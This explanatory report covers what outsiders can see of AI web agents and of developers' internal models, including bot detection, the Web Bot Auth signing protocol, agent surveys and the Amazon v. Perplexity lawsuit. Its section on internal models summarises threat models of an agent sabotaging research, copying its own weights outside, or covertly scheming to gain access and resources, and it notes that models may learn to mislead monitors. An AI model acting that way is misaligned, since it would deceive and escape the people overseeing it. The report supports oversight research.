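# What outsiders can and cannot see of AI agents on the web and of the internal models that AI developers use for research

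## Who can see an AI agent at work, and who can see an unreleased model

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Companies offer agents to the public for errands like shopping and booking flights. Developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models), also use agents internally to write code, run experiments and check other models.

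Outsiders have little visibility into AI agents on the web or the models that developers use internally. Visibility here means information about who uses these systems, and where, why and how. An online shop often cannot tell whether a visitor is a customer or a customer's AI agent. A government may not know that a powerful model exists until the developer announces it.

### The basic terms

OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, on January 23, 2025. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes it as typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser, much as a person does. The model is only one part of such a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the rest "scaffolding": the memory, browser and other tools, and the code that joins them to the model.

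An internal model is one that a developer uses inside its own organisation, whether or not it also sells the model. Internal deployment means using a model this way, for instance to review the code that engineers submit. Papers differ on whether a released model counts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to systems available only to the developer, while *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes models that outsiders can use. The wider definition is easier to apply. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adopts the narrow one, yet its opening example is Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic also sells, configured to access a developer's private code.

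Much of this internal work is AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI models. An agent doing AI R&D might change one setting in a training program, launch a small training run and compare the result with the previous one.

Agents can leave several kinds of record. An activity log is a stored list of what an agent received, did and produced ("14:02, opened product page; 14:03, added item to basket"). A transcript is the full record of one run, including, where the company keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers ("the cheapest pair is out of stock, so try the next one"). An automated monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones, such as a run in which an agent asked to fix a bug starts looking for passwords. Bengio and colleagues consider these monitors useful for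 spotting flawed reasoning but sometimes unreliable, and they warn that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. Transcripts are therefore better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it.

### One purchase, from the request to the shop's server

Suppose a user asks an agent to find running shoes under $100 and put them in a basket. The agent may run on a company's cloud servers or on the user's computer, as a browser extension like Claude for Chrome or a whole browser like OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The software captures the page, either as its underlying structure or as an annotated screenshot, and passes it to the model. The model returns an instruction, such as to click a particular button. Automation software carries out the click, the page changes, and the loop starts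 again.

Each time the browser requests a page, the shop's server receives a network address and a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. Scripts on the page can also collect details such as the screen size, the time zone, the gaps between keystrokes and the path of the mouse. The shop doesn't receive the user's instruction or the agent's chain of thought, and its operator can see the recorded behaviour but isn't told who or what produced it.

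Wang and colleagues measured how much such a record reveals. They built a website and sent seven commercial and open-source agents to it, 1,000 times each, to book flights, shop and post in a forum; 56 students did the same tasks. The agents differed from the students, and from one another, in how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. A classifier trained on those features detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare, a company that filters automated traffic for many websites, detected only one of them. A site that relies on ordinary bot protection will therefore probably miss these differences. They also may not hold more widely or for long, because the students came from a single university and later agents may behave more like people.

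### One experiment inside a developer

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer asks an internal agent to test whether a new mix of training data makes a model better at programming. The agent reads the company's private code, writes a script, starts a training run on the company's computers, reads the scores and drafts a summary. An automated monitor may check the transcript, and an employee may look at whatever the monitor flags. All of this can happen on machines the developer controls.

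The internal agent may also have powers that no customer's agent has. Kwon and Casper list write access to experimental code, the ability to launch training runs, and connections to other AI systems. They add that developers often do research with "helpful-only" models, which are built to comply with any request. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) extends the list to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), security controls, and the systems that run safety tests.

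The two tasks leave different observers with very different amounts of information.

| Observer | Agent shopping on the web | Agent running an experiment inside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Person who set the task | The instruction, the result and the steps that the product displays | The instruction, the code, the results and, if the company allows it, the transcript |
| Developer | What passes through its own servers, for as long as it keeps the records | Whatever it chooses to record and review |
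| Website or other outside party | Network address, user-agent string, account used, behaviour on the page | Nothing, unless the agent reaches its systems |
| Regulator | Usually nothing until a complaint, an investigation or a lawsuit | What the law makes the developer report, and what it volunteers |
| Public | Product documentation, and incidents that somebody publishes | Company publications, press reports and leaks |

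The "unless" in the right-hand column has already happened: OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board.

### Why websites cannot tell agents from people

Older bots were often easy to detect because they were simple programs that fetched pages in bulk. A browsing agent uses a real browser. Many agents run on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, and send the same user-agent string as millions of people's browsers. An agent on the user's own computer also shares the user's home network address, which removes another clue. If the user has logged in to an online shop, the agent works inside the user's own customer account.

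AI agents can identify themselves to websites, and some do, but *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) shows that the practice is uneven even among chatbots that only fetch pages. The study planted unique markers on websites and traced those that appeared in chatbots' answers back to the visitors that had collected them. Duck.ai's fetcher used its declared name. Grok got pages through visitors using the names Chrome, Safari or Googlebot, and another system, Solar, got them through visitors using four ordinary browser names.

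The widest survey of agents proper is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 prominent products as of December 31, 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the visitor is an AI. Only seven had both a stable user-agent string and a published range of network addresses that a site could check it against. The survey drew on public documents and correspondence, without testing the agents, so some products may disclose more than is documented, but a website operator has only the documentation to go by.

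An agent that identifies itself also risks being refused by sites that would have let it in unannounced. According to figures cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how shops treat automated customers, AI crawlers are the visitors that sites most often block completely in robots.txt, the file in which a site lists the automated visitors it will accept. On newly added sites, one large network now blocks bots that it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements by default. The same study mentions a legal dispute over a shopping agent that worked inside its users' accounts without identifying itself. A federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction against the agent in August 2026.

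No single company has all the records of an agent's purchase, even if each company involved keeps good ones. The shop has its server log, and the seller of the agent may have the instruction and the list of actions. Nearly all the agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a third company may hold the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone reconstructing a disputed purchase would have to get the records from each company and match them, and the shop may not know which companies to ask.

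### Why oversight misses internal models

In January 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a short essay called *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It criticized a framework that developers' safety policies shared with METR's own earlier work, in which a model is tested before the public gets it. Regulators treat cars, toys and medical devices this way, and it makes sense when the danger falls mainly on the customer. METR argued that a powerful model can endanger the public before it is released. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or an agent with unintended goals may sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm by employees or the agent, and it does little about theft. METR still considered such tests necessary, but it wanted developers to test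 earlier, at the least before widespread internal use, to monitor the models they use internally, and to tell the public how they manage the risks.

Kwon and Casper say the gap in regulation was inherited from product safety law, in which duties begin when a product enters the market. Release also produces evidence without any legal requirement, because users complain, researchers run experiments, journalists write stories and competitors look for weaknesses. An internal model produces no such evidence. Kwon and Casper contrast internal models with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site, and with drugs, for which companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. In European law, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says that whether the Act covers internal deployment at all "remains an open question". A later section covers the legal duties.

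Developers have their own reasons for keeping internal models secret. A model that speeds up research is worth more to a company if its rivals do not have it. METR concedes that secrecy also gives some protection against theft, because thieves are less likely to target a model they have not heard of. Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in April 2025, predicted that these incentives would grow. They argued that a company that automates its scarcest labour, AI researchers, pulls further ahead of its competitors and so has less and less reason to sell its best system.

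Researchers partly share that expectation. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The reasons they gave most often were competitive advantage (12 interviews) and the shortage of computing power, since a chip that serves customers cannot run experiments (10 interviews). But ten interviews included the opposing argument that developers must raise enormous sums and investors want to see revenue. Opinion was more divided when the interviewers asked specifically about models able to do AI research. Of the 20 people with a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the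 rest thought it would depend. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so the interviews are useful for the arguments they record but are a poor measure of opinion across the profession.

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, AI companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public, and may never release some. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. In August 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the leading international mathematics competition and did not plan to release it for months. Outsiders knew this model existed because OpenAI had said so.

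### Why a model that never comes out still matters

Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment lies "upstream" of release, so a model that stays inside a company can still affect people outside it. If an internal model writes the next model's training code, generates its training data or runs its safety tests, the internal model's faults can pass into the next model, which millions of people may use. Internal models can also serve as automated monitors of other models. A bad monitor could let misconduct through unnoticed, and a public test of the finished product would not necessarily reveal it.

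Stix and colleagues worried most about scheming, which they define as a system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developer did not intend. In their scenario, a developer unknowingly assigns such a system to AI R&D, or even to the work of its safety researchers, and the system gains access and resources with each generation of models. They also described how a company whose internal systems improve very quickly could accumulate power without democratic institutions detecting it in time to respond. They presented these as scenarios rather than findings, and acknowledged that there was no public evidence for or against the claim that companies were using internal systems with little scrutiny.

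The risks of internal models are hard to argue about because the lack of evidence is itself part of the complaint. The *International AI Safety Report* has not resolved this problem. Its 2025 edition stated that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". The 2026 edition, published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts and nominees from over 30 countries, still describes limited knowledge among the public and policymakers of how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy the most advanced models, and says this knowledge is most limited for internally deployed systems. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public, though they accept that some secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets. None of this establishes that internal use is going badly, but it does mean that a group with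 unusually good access to expertise could not find out how it was going.

### Different outsiders need different information

"Transparency" is too general a term for the remedy. The owner of a website that an agent has just visited needs to know immediately that the visitor is an agent and who is responsible for it. If something breaks, the owner needs a record linking the damage to a particular run. In 2024, researchers proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs to provide this kind of information. Even a thorough account of the model's abilities in biology would not help the owner.

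The public has a broader interest and needs less detail. METR gives the example that people who know a model can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene can learn to distrust pictures that might otherwise fool them. Citizens also need enough information to judge whether a developer's precautions are reasonable and to object if they are not. METR does not conclude that companies must announce every dangerous ability on the day they discover it. It compares such abilities to software flaws, which security researchers commonly report in private first.

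Regulators need to know early what a company's internal models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards apply and what has gone wrong. This is the most sensitive material, and much of it could help a thief or a competitor, so Stix and colleagues recommend giving it only to selected recipients, such as cleared employees and the relevant government agencies. Even with a confidential channel, regulators depend on the company to tell them what exists. Kwon and Casper point to a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 that would let officials request a developer's code, data and model weights. Officials could use that power on a purely internal system only if they already knew which company to investigate.

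## How a website could recognise an AI agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), published the year before OpenAI released its first agent, discusses what outsiders might need to know about agents and who could supply that information. It examines three measures. An agent identifier shows that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and sometimes which agent. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen, so that somebody can stop them. Activity logs record an agent's actions for later investigation. The paper presents these measures as options and recommends more research into their harms before anyone adopts them.

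Most of the paper concerns agents that a company runs for its users, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent. This company, called the agent's operator, receives all of the agent's inputs and outputs, so it can attach identifiers, monitor actions and keep logs without anyone else's help. An online shop that the agent visits receives only the requests sent to its own server.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

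The least intrusive identifier shows only that the visitor is an AI agent, which would be enough for a shop that has separate rules for automated visitors. A more intrusive one identifies a particular agent and links to an "agent card", which might list safety test results for the underlying model, the tools the agent can use, its goal and its user's identity. Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator who receives reports of an agent running financial scams. The regulator can use the identifier on the transactions to find the card and, through it, the operator, then ask the operator to investigate or shut the agent down. The operator would supply the identifier, but the paper leaves open whether the site, the bank, other agents or only the authorities should be able to read it.

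Monitoring can be less intrusive than it sounds because it doesn't require anyone to store anything. The paper compares it to a filter that deletes a harmful text message on arrival, as opposed to an archive of everybody's messages. An operator could check each action against a spending limit, for example, and pause a large purchase until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends a card when it suspects fraud. Sites can monitor the requests they receive too. The method works best for clear rules, since the monitor has to decide immediately. Some problems also involve many agents at once, such as shopping agents that together push up a price, and a monitor could catch these only by combining information about different users' agents. (A later section covers the monitoring that developers do of their own internal agents.)

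Logs help people investigate harm that takes time to appear. If a company's hiring agent is biased, nobody may notice until it has rejected applicants for a year, and an investigator will need records from the beginning. Operators and sites can both keep logs, either as brief summaries or as a record of every action. The operator's log is better for explaining why the agent did something, and the site's log is better for measuring the effect on the site.

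A detailed log is also the most intrusive of these measures. If an agent reads its user's email and files, its log is largely about the user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if agents take over much of what people do, information about agents becomes almost equivalent to information about people, and easier to collect because it all passes through the operator. Governments or operators could use it for surveillance. Some business customers already buy access to language models on condition that the seller keeps no logs, though Google's version of this promise still allowed the company to keep logs for 72 hours.

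The paper proposes collecting more data only where the risk is higher, and limiting what each group can see. The public might get statistics, researchers might get records without names, and an investigator might get one user's record after showing a compelling need. As a precedent, the US commodities regulator collects identifying details from traders whose transactions exceed a threshold. These limits would reduce the damage from routine access, but they depend on the operator and the government respecting them.

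### When users run their own agents

None of this works automatically without an operator. Anyone can download an open model, connect it to a browser and run it on a home computer or a rented server. Only the user can then keep a complete log, and they may choose not to. The agent has a monitor or an identifier only if the user adds one. A person planning fraud might choose this arrangement for that reason.

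Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and websites could also step in. Cloud companies could look for customers running very large numbers of agents and ask them to show that they have monitoring or identifiers in place. Websites could refuse agents that lack an identifier. A bank, for example, could accept agents only from operators it trusts. But cloud companies would miss a single agent on a laptop, and websites would miss an agent that uses the ordinary pages and behaves like a person. Websites could demand proof of identity for risky actions, though agents might forge or steal the documents.

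Both suggestions would also give a few companies a lot of power. A handful of firms dominate cloud computing, and the paper warns that monitoring all their customers would mean monitoring much of society. If useful sites admitted only agents from certified operators, users would have to choose one of those operators, even if it kept excessive logs or worked badly in their language.

Chan and colleagues propose several ways to limit this power. Free, open software could let people add identifiers to agents they run themselves, with independent bodies to certify them. This would follow the example of Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections. Governments could also require identifiers only for dangerous services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. Alternatively, the law could leave access open and treat users more leniently after an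 accident if they had followed the standards. Chan and colleagues accept that voluntary standards may reveal little about malicious users, who have no reason to follow them.

### The clues that sites use today

Websites already have several ways to identify their visitors, but all of them were weak even before AI agents arrived. The user-agent string is the easiest to fake because any program can send any string. A misleading string can also have a legitimate purpose. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that an agent built on Chromium may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, which leaves no good place to add that it is an agent.

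A network address is harder to fake. The operator publishes the addresses its agents use, and the site checks whether a request came from one of them. But many operators rent their addresses from a cloud company, which publishes them as its own, and little links them to the operator. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from a previous owner.

Robots.txt doesn't identify visitors, and compliance is voluntary. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) mentions reports that Anthropic and Perplexity renamed their scrapers when the old names appeared on blocklists. There is also disagreement about which programs robots.txt applies to. Its designers had crawlers in mind, which collect pages in bulk, and Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for one person works "just like a human assistant" and so needn't follow it.

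Sites can also recognise agents by their behaviour without the visitor's cooperation, as Wang and colleagues' classifier, described earlier, did successfully. But even an accurate classifier doesn't identify whose agent it has found, and each false alarm may turn away a paying customer. Operators can also adapt. Browser Use, a company that makes a browsing agent, advertises that its product gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles that sites have long used to block bots, are also becoming less effective because, according to Srinivasan, AI systems can now reliably solve many of them.

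### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is an attempt to give honest agents an identifier that others can't copy. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on it. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google wrote the group's current draft.

The method relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key creates signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them without being able to create new ones. A visit proceeds as follows:

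1. The operator generates the two keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one in a file at a standard location on its own domain.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software selects the parts of the request to sign. They must include the site's name or the full address of the page, along with the address that leads to the operator's keys.
3. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the public key, and signs all of this with the private key.
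4. The site fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.
5. The site decides whether to admit, slow down or block the agent.

Suppose the agent looking for running shoes belongs to an operator at agent.example and requests a page from shop.example. The request would contain these items, adapted from the example in Meunier and Major's draft with invented names and placeholder codes.

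| Part of the request | Example value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request line | GET /running-shoes | Asks for the page |
| Host | shop.example | Names the site |
| Signature-Agent | The secure web address of agent.example | Points to the operator's public keys |
| Signature-Input: signed parts | "@authority" and "signature-agent" | Lists what the signature covers, here the site's name and the Signature-Agent entry |
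| Signature-Input: created | 1700000000 | Gives the time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| Signature-Input: expires | 1700011111 | Ends the signature's validity, about three hours later |
| Signature-Input: keyid | ba3e64== | Gives the fingerprint of the public key |
| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | Names the protocol |
| Signature | abc== | Carries the signature itself |

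The shop's server has never dealt with agent.example, so it fetches the operator's key file and picks the key that matches the fingerprint. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request it received: the site's name, the operator's address, the two times and the other settings. If the signature matches this text and has not expired, the request passes. If anyone has changed the expiry time or redirected the request to a different shop, the check fails. The server can keep the key for later visits, and the draft's sample file sets a limit of one day.

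Sometimes the server can't check a request's signature, for instance because the operator's key file is offline. Meunier and Major recommend recording such a request as "unverified", separately from requests with a bad signature, and treating that status as one clue among others.

As the draft points out, the signature in the example covers the shop's name but not the page. Anyone who intercepted the request could therefore attach the same signature to a different request to that shop for the next three hours, and the shop would attribute that request to agent.example. An operator can prevent this by also signing the page address, the type of request, and a digest of any data the agent submits, such as an order form. The draft recommends signing these parts but doesn't require it, and it advises operators to let signatures last no more than 24 hours.

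Theft of the private key is more serious. The operator can remove the matching public key from its file, but the protocol provides no way to notify sites that have saved a copy, so they will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh it.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever signed those parts of the request had a private key matching a public key published at agent.example. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key there and produce valid signatures the same day. Meunier and Major state that a signature doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

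The signature also doesn't establish the agent's purpose. An operator can add a signed line declaring that the agent is shopping, but the shop then knows only where the declaration came from, not whether it is true. A proposal before the IETF, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish their identity, purpose and expected rate of requests in a standard format, but these would also be the operators' own statements.

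Signatures let a shop recognise an operator it has dealt with before. If agent.example behaved well last month, the shop can give it more freedom this month, and if it caused trouble, the shop can block it. The draft includes nothing to stop an operator with a bad record from moving to a new address, but the shop will have no history with that address. Signatures are therefore much more useful to a shop that reserves privileges for operators it knows than to one that admits every valid signer.

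The working group's charter, published on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, excludes authenticating the person behind an agent. The draft warns that a key tied to an individual could be used for tracking, and it favours keys that represent a company or a role. The main reply to the privacy objection is that the shop learns which operator is responsible, but only the operator knows which customer gave the instruction. If the agent does damage, the shop can complain to the operator, and a court or regulator can seek the customer's name if necessary.

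That arrangement works less well for people who run their own agents, because the user is then the responsible party. The draft's example of a request with two signatures includes an agent at "agent.alice.example". If Alice used that address everywhere, every site she sent the agent to could recognise it as hers. Changing the key wouldn't help, since sites identify the agent by its address. She could sign through a company instead, but then the company could know where her agent goes.

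Shops complain that an operator's signature reveals too little. If one of an agent's thousands of customers uses it to try stolen passwords, the signature is the same as for every other customer. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) criticises agents for hiding users from the sites they visit. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare now offers its customers a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for one account behind a shared agent, so that a site can act against that account and leave the others alone. This seems a reasonable compromise for stolen passwords and disputed orders, but it sacrifices some privacy. A lasting code lets a site connect a person's visits, and if several sites received the same code, they could compare their records.

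Web Bot Auth also doesn't identify agents that don't sign their requests. The charter excludes techniques for telling such bots from people, and Meunier and Major say that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated, human or hiding anything. The protocol is therefore much better at catching impostors than at finding agents. If an operator says it signs all its agents' requests, and does, an unsigned visitor using its name is probably a fake. But if an agent presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, the site has no operator's name to check and has to judge the visitor by its behaviour.

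### Who signs, and who checks

The technique is already in use but is not yet a standard. Meunier (2025) announced two early drafts to other IETF engineers in May 2025, and the IETF approved the working group on October 23 of that year. The IETF slides *WebBotAuth Charter* record that after its first meeting the group had no clear view of the scope of its work. The charter called for the group to send a specification to the IETF's approving committee by April 2026, but the group adopted Meunier and Major's text as a working draft only on September 1, 2026, and had not sent it to the committee by then. The draft will expire on March 5, 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it. RFC 9421, the general format for signing web requests, is already a published specification.

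Several large companies have started signing their agents' requests anyway. OpenAI was an early adopter, with ChatGPT Agent. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*, Google signs some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages when a user asks for them, but tells site owners to keep relying mainly on network addresses and user-agent strings. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing a few requests from its Muse agent around October 12, 2026 without announcing it, and that the bot-detection company DataDome noticed. The *Detectable Bots Directory* from Fingerprint, another bot-detection company, also lists some smaller products as signing, including AGI Agent and Anchor Browser.

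Most shops will probably leave signature checks to a company that already filters their traffic. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes such a service. Akamai checks the signature on its own servers and places the verified visitor in its bot directory, and the customer chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block that visitor.

Web Bot Auth could still concentrate power, even though no central office issues identities and any operator with a domain can publish a key without asking permission. Somebody has to decide whether to let in an agent from an unfamiliar address, and few shop owners have time to investigate. The charter leaves reputation out of the group's work, so companies like Akamai and Cloudflare are likely to make that judgement. A small operator could follow the protocol perfectly and still lose access to much of the web because it is missing from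 two or three private lists. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, since it sells these controls, and one of its engineers co-wrote the draft.

The charter recognises the danger and tells the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to produce guidance that addresses the openness of the web. Sites can also do their own checking with free software, but most might not, for the same reasons that they already pay somebody else to filter their traffic.

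### How many agents identify themselves

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products, provides a baseline from just before Google and Meta began their tests. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates, which they found through searches with language models and compared with existing lists. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act on its surroundings and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be available to the public, usable without programming skills, and important by at least one measure, such as having a developer worth at least $1 billion. They selected 12 chat products with agent features, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work.

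Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, using public documents and product demonstrations. The same person filled in a given field for every agent, and a second person reviewed each entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

On that evidence, websites had few ways to recognise AI agents at the end of 2025. A site could check seven of the 30 agents by user-agent string and IP address, but six others resembled human visitors, with Chrome-like strings and home or local network addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 16 agents, the researchers found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the product gains access to websites. Six companies said that their crawlers respect robots.txt, but agents that carry out tasks for a user often ignore it.

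Operators have a reason not to identify their agents, since sites may block those that are identified. If sites block every declared agent, identification will mainly penalise honest operators. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over its Comet browser, the subject of the next section, grew out of this conflict between sites and operators.

Cloudflare replies that blanket blocking cannot last, because once agents make up most of a site's traffic, the site can't turn them all away without losing its customers. Rijo notes that the company gives neither a current figure for agent traffic nor a date for this shift, so the argument is a forecast by a firm that sells the alternative. The narrower controls Cloudflare offers in the meantime may be more useful. They let a site block some agents only on pages with advertisements, so a declared agent could still buy shoes from a shop that doesn't want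 it reading the shop's magazine. Operators have more reason to identify their agents when sites give known agents something that unknown ones don't get, such as higher request limits or access to the checkout.

A shop that recognises an agent might next want to know how safe it is, which the agent card proposed by Chan and colleagues was meant to show. Many cards would be nearly blank, because Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the index's 240 entries on safety, testing and social impact (eight for each of 30 agents). Twenty-five agents had no published results from the company's own safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Fifteen referred to a general safety framework, but only four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. A report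 on the model alone may not cover dangers that come from the agent's tools, memory and permissions.

The gaps were largest among office platforms, where 66 percent of the safety entries were empty, compared with 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the products from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in only one. The index includes only publicly available products, so it has no entries for agents that companies use only internally. Chan and colleagues had included such agents in their definition of deployment, and thought visibility into them could be particularly important when the organisation using them performs a crucial function for society.

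## Amazon v. Perplexity and the duty of an agent to identify itself

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet works much like Chrome but has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Amazon wants the Assistant to identify itself when it visits Amazon's store and to stay out if Amazon refuses it. Perplexity replies that customers may shop with whatever AI they choose. The companies' lawsuit led to the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

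### What Amazon can see when Comet shops

Suppose a customer who has logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy batteries. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, explains that the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the store. Only the browser on the customer's computer contacts Amazon.

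TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that Comet uses the customer's own network address and Chrome's user-agent string. A visit from Comet can therefore look ordinary to Amazon.

Perplexity sees much more because it receives the customer's request and the screenshots. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* describes a proposed class action, filed on November 27, 2026, in which two users allege that Comet also sends Perplexity the address of every site they visit, even after they switch off tracking. No court has ruled on the allegation yet.

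### Amazon's complaint and Perplexity's reply

*Demand to Cease and Desist*, by Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025), gives Amazon's account of a dispute that began before Comet. In November 2024, Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature was ordering goods for customers through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached an agreement. In early August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in the store and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the agent's user-agent string after the block.

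In the letter, dated October 31, 2025, Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Amazon sued within days under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the part of the CFAA at issue, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information from it. Amazon also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

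Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, quotes the main passages of the complaint. Amazon said its Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, and that Comet "covertly poses as a human customer". It also said criminals could hijack the agent to steal customers' data, and that Comet spoiled the personalised shopping experience Amazon had spent decades building.

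Perplexity answered in a blog post titled "Bullying is not innovation". It argued that an agent acting at a user's direction has the "same permissions" as the user, according to *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing*. On that view, the agent has no more duty to identify itself than the user does. Perplexity also said that Amazon's real objection was commercial, because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. On appeal, Perplexity added that Amazon was trying to promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

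### What the courts decided

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, although she had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. She found "strong evidence" that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) identifies whether the customer's permission is enough as a central question in the case, and Chesney held at this stage that it was not. As evidence of Amazon's loss, she cited the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

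As Mondaq reports, the injunction barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected. The injunction never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put it on hold.

On August 4, 2026, three appeals judges vacated the injunction. Their decision depended on the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court has defined as entering a computer system or a part of one. At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer had argued that Perplexity must be accessing the store, because "everything stops" if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details without Apple accessing Amazon. The judges concluded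 that the customer enters Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send instructions, but the judges held that this alone doesn't amount to entry.

Neither side had a precedent that quite fitted. Amazon relied on Facebook's win against Power Ventures, which kept causing messages to go out on Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. But the court there had assumed access without discussing it. Perplexity relied on a case about a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook sent to users, whereas the Assistant actively moves around Amazon's site. Since the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, the judges resolved any ambiguity against liability. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of customers who had only helped Perplexity gain access.

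Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon and complained that the ruling left it unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court denied the request on September 10, so the August ruling stands.

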